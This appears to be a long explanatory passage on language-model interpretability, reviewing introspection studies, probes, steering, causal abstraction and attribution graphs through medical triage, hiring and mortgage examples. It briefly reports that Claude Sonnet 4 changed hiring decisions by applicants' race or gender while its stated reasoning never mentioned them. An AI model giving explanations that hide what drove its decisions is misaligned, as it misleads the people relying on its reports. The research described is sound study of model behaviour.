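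Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second character of what they would write in response to a prompt. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly about 32 percent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself tended to change too. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those involving longer answers.

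This is evidence that a model can use information about itself that isn't in the behavioural record. But a model might be able to predict its answer without being able to explain it. It might run much the same computation again, then report the second character of the result. Similarly, a person can predict that they would choose tea over coffee without knowing why.

Comparisons between models have also failed to show introspection. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open-weight models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The answers could be accurate because both models had learned the same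 facts about English, so agreement between a model's report and its behaviour is weak evidence of introspection when any similar model would have given the same report.

More direct evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it very rarely reported an injected thought when there was none. The model could not have inferred the concept from the prompt. Still, noticing an unusually strong concept is much simpler than reporting how far an applicant's debts, income and religion each affected a loan decision. To test that ability, researchers would have to alter one of those influences inside the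 model and check whether its explanation changed to match.

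## Measuring and altering the inside of a model

Researchers who can see a model's activations can search them for information about a case, or change them while the model is running and see whether the decision changes. This means they don't have to rely on the model's choices or explanations. Finding information inside a model is much easier than showing that the model's decisions depend on it.

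### Reading activations

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. Information about urgency may be spread over many of these numbers, so researchers look for patterns across them.

A probe is a small statistical program that predicts a fact about a text from the model's activations. To build one for emergencies, researchers collect cases that doctors have labelled, record the activations for each case, and fit a formula such as

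log-odds of an emergency = constant + the sum, over the 3,584 numbers, of weight × activation

They then test the formula on cases they left out of the fitting. If it predicts well, the activations contain enough information to recover the doctors' labels. But the probe is a separate program fitted to those labels, and the model itself may never combine its activations in that way.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect ranking scores 100 percent. The measure doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling a case an emergency.

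A sparse autoencoder is a program that can find patterns in a model's activations that nobody specified in advance. It is trained to reproduce the activations accurately by combining only a few patterns, called features, at a time from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to blood tests and another to the answer key of a quiz. The labels are interpretations, and the reconstruction loses some of the original information. Like a probe, an autoencoder can show that a pattern is present without showing whether the model uses it.

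### Changing activations

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a case and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose the clinic's model refers the man whose wife insisted he come in, but doesn't refer an otherwise identical man who came alone. If copying one layer's activations from the first man's run into the second's produces a referral, something in those activations can change the decision. In ablation, researchers delete a pattern from the activations to see whether the decision depends on it.

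Steering adds a pattern to the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

The steering direction is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of texts. Steering at a strength of 1 shifts the activations by that difference, and higher strengths can push them far beyond anything the texts produce. Some researchers first rescale the direction to a length of 1, so strengths in different studies aren't comparable.

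A simplified example is a layer with only three activations. The first records the patient's sex, and no later layer uses it. The second records how alarming the symptoms are, and raises the score of "refer". The third would also raise that score if it were active, but it is zero for every real patient. A probe could read the patient's sex perfectly from the first activation, although that activation has no influence on the decision. Copying the second activation from a severe case into a mild one might produce a referral, which would show that it influences the decision. Steering the third away from zero might also produce a referral, although it plays no part in the model's ordinary decisions.

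### A triage probe that outperformed its model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use information inside models to correct the models' triage errors. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard and 256 to be benign. The hazards ranged from severe allergic reactions to drug interactions and breaches of privacy. Each model wrote advice in its own words. A program then searched the advice for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", and counted a hazard as caught if any of them appeared.

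By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent, and raised 40 false alarms. A probe on the same model's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent at the best layer. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-percentage-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

Those two percentages measure different things. A model could rank all 400 cases perfectly and still catch only 45 percent of the hazards if it recommended action only in the most obvious ones. The probe's yes-or-no classifications allow a fairer comparison. About 96 percent were correct, with 15 errors in 400 cases, so the probe missed at most 15 hazards.

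The phrase search also made the model look worse than it was. The prompt presented the model as an assistant to a care coordinator, so it often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list of phrases. When the researchers improved the search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, which left a much smaller gap. Qwen had recommended action for about half of the hazards it had supposedly missed.

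Did the model know about the hazards it missed? One reason for doubt is that the cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 were real messages about Medicaid patients, with only 12 hazards. A probe that recognised nothing but the source would already do well:

- In 67 percent of hazard–benign pairs, the physician wrote the hazard and the benign case is a real message, so the probe ranks them correctly.
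- In 30 percent, both cases come from the same source, so they tie and count as half.
- In the remaining 2 percent, the probe ranks them the wrong way round.

This gives an AUROC of about 83 percent without any medical information. Basu and colleagues don't report results within each source, but their overall figure limits how poor those results could be. The probe misranked fewer than 700 of the 36,864 possible pairs. Even if all those errors were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the probe would have ranked 92 percent of them correctly, so source alone can't explain the result. For pairs of real messages, which are closer to a clinic's work, the same calculation guarantees only about 70 percent.

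A more serious problem is that the probe did almost as well at the very start of the model, with an AUROC of 96 percent at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing of the text. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a case, so a probe at that layer is much like a program that counts words. Words like "overdose" may be enough to identify most of the hazards. If so, the probe learned from the doctors' labels which words signal danger, and its success is weak evidence that the model had recognised the danger itself.

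The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the model had access to information it didn't always act on. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe for this information as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human. This would work even if the model never used the information, as long as the probe also performed well on new patients.

### Trying to correct the missed hazards

The researchers then altered activations to see whether the models would catch more hazards. They also used Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that passes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which an operator can turn up or down. The table gives the main results, with the effect of altering random concepts, features or directions where they tested it:

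| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random change: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Qwen: 20 autoencoder features set to high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen: patching at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – |
| Qwen: patching at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – |
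| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | – |

For Steerling, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Turning these concepts off corrected more errors than turning them up, which is odd if they signal danger. Turning off random concepts did about as well, so most of the changes probably came from disturbing the model in general. More than 99.9 percent of the concept values were below 0.01, so the named concepts seem to carry very little of the information that determines the advice. Building a readable part into a model doesn't guarantee that its decisions pass through that part.

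In the autoencoder experiment, altering features changed no decisions. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But they had trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, which is fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. Developers normally use hundreds of millions of tokens or more. They also altered only 20 of the 3,695 features associated with hazards, in a single layer. Altering random features had no effect either, so the edits may have been too weak.

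The patching and steering experiments were nearly the same. In both, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for hazards that Qwen caught and hazards it missed, then added it while the model ran. What they call patching is therefore steering in the sense used here. At a low strength, this direction corrected as many cases as it spoiled, and so did a random direction. The best result came at layer 23 with a strength of 10, where steering corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections, but the researchers ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength. At a strength of 5, the chosen direction gained ten more detections than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it gained. This suggests that the chosen direction had a specific effect.

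Even this success is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tried to correct, so it may work less well on new ones. They also used the original phrase search to decide which hazards Qwen had missed, so the direction may partly capture how the model words its advice. They report the effects only for hazards, so it is unclear whether steering also caused false alarms by making the model recommend action more often for everyone.

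In the experiments, several simple edits failed to fix most errors in two small models. Basu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be fundamental to steering, but better autoencoders, edits to several layers at once or larger models could give different results.

### Lettered options and free text

The form of the question can also affect triage errors. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used 60 cases based on those Ramaswamy's team gave ChatGPT Health. Three small models answered each case by choosing one of four lettered options and, separately, in free text. Gemma 3 4B gave an acceptable answer 72 percent of the time in free text and 55 percent with lettered options. Gemma 3 12B did 10 points worse in free text. Qwen3-8B did 7 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

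The researchers looked for the point inside the models where the formats began to matter. A probe using activations on the patient's description could identify the cases that might need emergency care with an AUROC of 95 to 100 percent. The format couldn't have affected this result, because the models read from left to right and the lettered options came after the description. At the last token before the model chose a letter, the AUROC fell to 87 percent for Gemma 3 4B, 84 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 53 percent for Qwen.

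A figure of 53 percent is close to guessing, yet Qwen must have used some information about urgency, because it chose acceptable letters for most patients at every level of urgency. The information may have been in a form the probe couldn't read, or it may have reached the final token in a later layer than the one the researchers examined. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

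The researchers also tried to change Gemma 3 4B's lettered answers. In one experiment they removed three features that responded to the answer key, and in another they subtracted the average difference in activations between the two formats. These edits changed between 0 and 2 of the 60 answers, both from one acceptable option to another. But the edits were small. Removing the features changed the activations by about 0.4 percent of their size on average and by at most 11 percent, and subtracting the format difference changed them by at most 7 percent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't claim to have found why the format affects the answers, and they plan to patch activations at the final token next.

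A behavioural test was more informative. The researchers tried every way of assigning the four letters to the four options. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 55 percent under the original assignment and averaged 70 percent under the others, close to its free-text result. Much of its apparent difficulty with triage therefore came from which letter stood for which option.

### Points, pain and pleasure

Edits to activations can change choices in other settings. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied a game in which Gemma 2 9B chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The model chose 3 every time when nothing else was at stake. When the prompt said that choosing 3 would cause momentary pain, even mild pain, the model almost always chose 2. It also usually chose 2 when that option came with pleasure rated from 1 to 10, but almost never when the prompt described the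 pleasure in words such as "mild" or "intense".

Probes of the first two layers could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, while a program that counted words reached an AUROC of only 74 percent. This gap probably has more to do with how the researchers fitted the word-counting program than with whether the model represents more than the wording. Each prompt contained either the word "pain" or the word "pleasure", so a well-fitted word count should also have been perfect.

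They then steered the model along the difference between its average activations for pleasure and pain. Without steering, the model's score for the answer "2" was 1.25 higher than its score for "3", which gives "2" a probability of 78 percent if we ignore all other answers. At layer 15, the strongest steering towards pleasure raised this to 90 percent, and the strongest steering towards pain lowered it to 42 percent. Weak steering had almost no effect. Steering the output of layer 14's attention step, which moves information between tokens, had the largest effects, with the probability ranging from 28 to 96 percent.

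To check their method, Bianco and Shiller steered along the direction that directly raises the score of "2" relative to "3". This shifted the difference between the scores by 50 to 59 points, compared with at most 2.2 points for the pleasure direction. The check confirms that their edits reached the output, but it would take a comparison with random directions of the same size to show that the smaller effect was specific to pain and pleasure.

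Patching gave little evidence that the model normally relies on this direction. Replacing all the activations for the final token at layer 15 with the average for pain or pleasure prompts left the scores unchanged, and deleting the pleasure direction shifted them by only 0.125. At layer 13, steering towards pleasure actually made "2" less likely. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model may spread the relevant information over many places, so that changing one makes little difference. They examined only the first 16 of its 42 layers, and ran some tests on few prompts. They stress that none of this is evidence that the model feels anything.

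### Generosity in the dictator game

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects and used better controls. It tested Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Given $100 to divide, the model gave away an average of 46 percent when the prompt called it simply "a decision maker", 49 percent when the prompt called it generous and 22 percent when it was called selfish.

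The researchers used an existing autoencoder to pick out the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, including versions with other sums and wordings. They found 328 features that were active mainly on multi-step reasoning tasks, and 327 that were active mainly on quicker judgments, such as whether a film review was positive. They then gave the model the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt.

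Replacing the reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the prompts. Replacing the quick-judgment features lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random sample of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. The random sample's small effect makes it unlikely that the 10.3-point drop came only from the size of the edit. The researchers used values that the model had produced itself, so the result also doesn't depend on an unnaturally strong intervention.

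The team next combined the differences in the classified features into a steering direction and applied it to the model in other games, without telling the model to be generous or selfish. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. As the investor, the model normally sent 16 percent of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43 percent, and steering towards selfishness lowered it to 3 percent. Steering also had the expected effects on offers in a bargaining game and contributions to a shared fund.

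Steering hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which suggests that it didn't simply make the model write larger or smaller numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering may have little effect when the model already assigns a high probability to one answer. A better control would be a task where the model picks a number, with no correct answer and no connection to sharing.

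These results are good evidence that the features affect how the model responds to the words "generous" and "selfish", but weaker evidence about why it gives away 46 percent when the prompt contains neither word. The steering direction may act like an added instruction to play a generous or selfish character, which would also explain why it works in other games. To learn whether the features affect giving under the neutral prompt, researchers could delete them and see whether the model gives less.

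### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

Hiring experiments come closer to testing ordinary decisions, because the researchers tried to remove a bias the models already had. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts also described the employer or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men by up to 12 percentage points.

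The models' decisions varied with applicants' race or gender, but their reasoning did not show this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions about 63 CVs depending on these attributes and never mentioned either as a factor.

For four open-weight models, the researchers found directions associated with race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. They then removed the differences along these directions at every token and in every layer:

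new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the average position along the race direction is 4 for one group and 6 for the other, every applicant gets a position of 5. This is meant to make the groups indistinguishable along that direction, whereas steering pushes all the decisions one way.

The edit reduced every bias to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, a bias of 11 points almost disappeared. The directions came from short invented descriptions but worked on real CVs. They also worked when the CVs had no names and indicated race only through membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. The edit is therefore less likely to have merely blocked a reaction to particular names. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan only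 roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models, and generalised poorly to other prompts.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* provides further evidence of transfer. Directions learned from one prediction task significantly reduced racial bias in seven of eight combinations of direction and dataset. Directions based on simple swaps of race reduced bias more than those based on versions rewritten by a language model, but had more side effects, including some loss of accuracy.

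The hiring edit also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest drop in Gemma 3 12B. In the realistic setting, that model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by accepting more people from the less favoured one would raise the average by only 6 points, not 13.5. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judged applicants. Comparing it with edits along random directions would help show how much of that change came from disturbing the model in general.

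### Presence, influence and control

A model can represent an applicant's race without race affecting its decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was more common among Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate and with similar confidence. Yet the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer, almost to the last.

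When the researchers added this difference to the activations in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Pushing approved applications with White-associated names towards the average for Black-associated names had a much larger effect than the opposite push. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the opposite push had the larger effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the models retain a hidden bias that tests of outputs alone can't detect.

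In their edits, the researchers multiplied the difference by between 5 and 40. Changing the name on an application produces the difference at its natural size, and that didn't change approval rates. Race was present in the activations, and the researchers could use it to control decisions, but it had no detectable influence on ordinary approvals. An applicant who wants to know whether race affected a mortgage decision learns more from the matched applications than from the steering.

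*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in hiring. Steering models along a direction associated with expertise changed how often they hired people, and applicants' positions along that direction differed by race and gender. But hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. If the models normally use this direction, the differences in position may have been too small to affect many decisions, or something else may have offset them.

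To show that information influences a model's decisions, researchers need to remove it or replace it with naturally occurring values, then see whether ordinary decisions change. The hiring edit comes closest, because neutralising race and gender removed most of an existing bias. The generosity experiment used natural values, but only to explain the difference between two instructions. A null result is harder to interpret, because a model may carry the same information along several routes, and blocking one may change nothing even if the decision depends on that information.

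A hospital that wants to correct a model's triage errors by editing the model needs to know how many errors the edit fixes in new patients, how many correct decisions it makes wrong, and what else it changes. The hospital might not care whether the edit acts on the original cause of the errors.

Information inside a model that doesn't affect its decisions now can affect them later. Tripathy and Buckmann found that another language model could rewrite the mortgage prompt until the decisions became biased against applicants with Black-associated names, and that retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters could also make it biased. In the hiring tests, adding a description of the employer was enough to bring out a bias. Karvonen and Marks saw signs that models with more race- and gender-related features in simple tests became more biased in realistic ones, but they tested too few models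 to be confident. If that pattern holds, looking inside a model could help auditors decide which biases to test for before the model's prompt changes.

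## From a rule that fits the choices to the computation behind them

Suppose a model's referrals fit a cost ratio of nine to one, and a probe can decode the risk of an emergency from its activations. These findings wouldn't establish that the model weighs risk against cost, because the rule might fit for another reason and the model might not use the information that the probe decodes. To show that the model computes its choices this way, researchers have to find parts of it that play the roles of risk and cost, and show that changing them changes the choice as the rule predicts.

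### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information, now known as Marr's levels:

- What does the system compute, and why?
- By what procedure does it compute this?
- In what machinery does the procedure run?

A fitted rule answers only the first question, and only for cases like those tested. The clinic's model might refer a patient whenever referring has the lower expected cost, but at least two procedures would produce exactly those referrals. An expected-cost procedure calculates (1 − p) × F and p × M and picks the action with the smaller figure. A threshold procedure calculates F ÷ (F + M) and refers the patient if p is above it. Answering the third question would mean identifying which activations, in which layers, hold p and the other quantities.

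The two procedures agree for every possible patient, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. A researcher with access to the model's internals could, because the expected-cost procedure stores the cost of referring and the cost of not referring as separate numbers, and the researcher could change one without changing the other. The hospital has no reason to care which of these two procedures its model uses, but it should care when two procedures agree on the test cases and differ on next month's patients.

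### A swap with a prediction attached

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it takes for a model to carry out a procedure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, sets out a version for neural networks, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about what happens inside a model. The researcher writes the proposed procedure as a few variables, such as risk and threshold, and matches each one to a part of the model. The researcher then tests the match with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction for every swap. This involves running the model on one case, copying the activations of the part that supposedly holds a variable into a run on another case, and comparing the resulting choice with the one the procedure gives when that variable alone is replaced.

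Two hypothetical models each read a patient's notes and an instruction about how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. One, the weighing model, estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold implied by the instruction. The other, the phrase model, ignores the instruction and refers anyone whose notes contain the words "chest pain".

| Case | Notes | Cost ratio in the instruction | Risk | Threshold | Weighing model | Phrase model |
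|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man of 67, chest pain and sweating | 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Refer | Refer |
| B | Woman of 59, chest pain on stairs | 9 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Refer | Refer |
| C | Woman of 52, dizzy on standing | 9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Do not refer | Do not refer |
| D | Man of 61, short of breath since morning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Do not refer | Do not refer |
| E (new) | Man of 20, chest pain where a ball hit him | 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Do not refer | Refer |

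The models give the same results in cases A to D, so a test using only those cases can't distinguish them. Case E does, because the words are present but the risk is low.

A swap can also separate the two models, but not every swap does. Suppose the researcher has found a place in the model that seems to hold the risk estimate, and copies its contents from case A into case C. In the weighing model, this raises the risk from 0.08 to 0.40, which is above the threshold, so the model refers. In the phrase model, the place would instead record whether the notes mention chest pain, and copying it from A into C makes that model refer too. A researcher who stopped there might report having found a risk estimate in the phrase model, which has none.

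Copying the same place from A into D is more informative. The weighing model now has a risk of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.50, so it still does not refer, while the phrase model registers chest pain and refers. The researcher could have found this difference without opening the model, by putting A's notes and D's instruction in one prompt, but the swap also provides evidence that the decision passes through that place.

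Real models rarely match a simple procedure every time, so researchers calculate a score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, defines it as

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the model and the procedure give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

A high score can mislead when most swaps shouldn't change the decision. If the procedure predicts a new decision in only 30 of 100 swaps, copying an irrelevant part of the model leaves every decision unchanged and still scores 70 percent. Swaps that should change the decision therefore need a separate score from swaps that shouldn't.

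### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the account is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

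The researchers tried both of the usual ways to find an explanation. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total. The other way is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that match its variables when their values are swapped. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

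Some of these explanations may be compatible. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the intact network may use both. But one circuit can't produce its output through hundreds of different sequences of logical steps, at least if the steps are meant to describe what its neurons do. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which makes it easier for many different interpretations to fit.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem would disappear in bigger networks with harder tasks. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number fell as they added functions, up to about four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.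 Nobody can list the circuits in a language model, so it remains possible that its much richer task allows fewer explanations, though Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this has to show why.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle the matter in their experiments. They ask whether we should really dismiss a quite different account because it uses one more neuron. They also consider the view that uniqueness is unnecessary, since an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. That view suits the hospital as long as all the surviving explanations give the same forecast for its patients. If one of them forecasts a missed heart attack and another doesn't, the hospital needs to know which is right. (If they agree about every possible patient and every possible intervention, the disagreement becomes the philosophical one about patterns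 and mechanisms.)

### When any translation is allowed

In a language model, a variable such as risk probably involves many activations at once. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert back. They usually allow only rotations, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This assumes that models store information linearly, but some evidence suggests that they don't always.

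Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if researchers may use any reversible translation. Under some fairly mild conditions, they can then match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations will produce each possible output.

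Under those conditions, the activations in a layer still identify the whole input. A complicated enough translation can use them to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and set activations that lead to that output. The swaps then give exactly the predicted results, but the translation has done the algorithm's computation. In the clinic example, the phrase model would pass a test for weighing risk against cost on any set of cases where it makes the right referrals.

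Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm notes which of the two people is the giver and then names the other one. With a flexible translation, the swaps matched this algorithm 100 percent of the time in language models that couldn't do the task at all because their parameters were still random. The swaps also matched the algorithm, though less perfectly, in two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

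These translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but scored low when the names hadn't appeared in the training sentences. Researchers can therefore check a translation by fitting it on one kind of case and testing it on another. For a referral model, they could fit the translation on heart patients and test it on patients with head injuries.

Restricting the translation to rotations also helps. As one of the models learned the task, its score under rotations rose roughly in step with its ability, as it should if the measure is trustworthy. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may have contributed part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption in this case, but say that they can't justify it formally and that researchers have no principled rule for deciding how complicated a translation to allow.

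Makelov and colleagues had raised a related problem earlier. They argued that a swap may activate a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't use in normal operation, and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues defended the method, replying in part that an account found this way still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Both can be right, because an account can be useful for those purposes even if it doesn't describe the model's ordinary computation.

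Later work treats this as a statistical problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. This happened because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests they ran. Many methods for interpreting AI likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The paper recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For the clinic, this would mean comparing the weighing account with the phrase account on the same swaps, then repeating the search on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the real model is only weak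 evidence for what it found.

### A traced diagnosis

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to give accounts of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. One prompt described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, who had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

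To trace the answer, the researchers first built a replacement model by training 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the original model's neurons. For this prompt, they then computed how strongly each active feature increased or decreased the activity of others, and which features raised the score of the answer. They removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings. The result, called an attribution graph, is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

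In this graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, although the word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy had by far the largest influence, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms, including the two in the model's likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

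Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to check it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph, which would be surprising if the suppression had merely disrupted the model. But decreased appetite accompanies many illnesses, and this was only one prompt.

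Another example in the same paper comes closer to the test that causal abstraction requires. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. If Claude was finding the state and then its capital, the answer should have changed to "Sacramento", and it did. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step procedure was only part of the computation. The equivalent test for the pregnant patient would be to put in features for a disease that the prompt doesn't suggest and see whether Claude asks about that disease's symptoms.

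The graphs leave out a good deal:

- The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly. The researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret those terms.
- The graphs take the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original run without explaining them.
- Pruning and grouping remove many active features, including some for other medical concepts.

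Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published examples are the successes. Even for those, they say the diagrams show only a small fraction of what the model does.

One of their less clear-cut medical cases is closer to the clinic's problem. A man of 45 had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. Claude asked whether he had chest pain. Features for heart failure were active, with clear connections from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness. Features for a blocked heart artery were also active, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to them. The graph showed medical concepts in detail, but the researchers couldn't tell from it whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses, had been influenced by the danger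 of a blocked artery, or both. In decision theory, the first would be a belief and the second a loss.

### Reading individual neurons

A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread partly fills the gap left by attention. It adds a way to trace why attention moves information from one token to another. The researchers used this method to confirm some hypotheses that they couldn't check when they published the traced cases, though they list many open questions.

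A larger change in 2026 is that several groups now argue that neurons, the model's own units, are readable. Lindsey's team used a replacement model because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If researchers could build their diagrams from neurons instead, they could trace the model itself, which would remove one source of error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits through them.

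Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, makes the boldest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. By this count, roughly 90 percent of the units in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against taking these figures as precise, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

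Judging a neuron by its effect helps explain why earlier researchers saw more neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Facts still depended on many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

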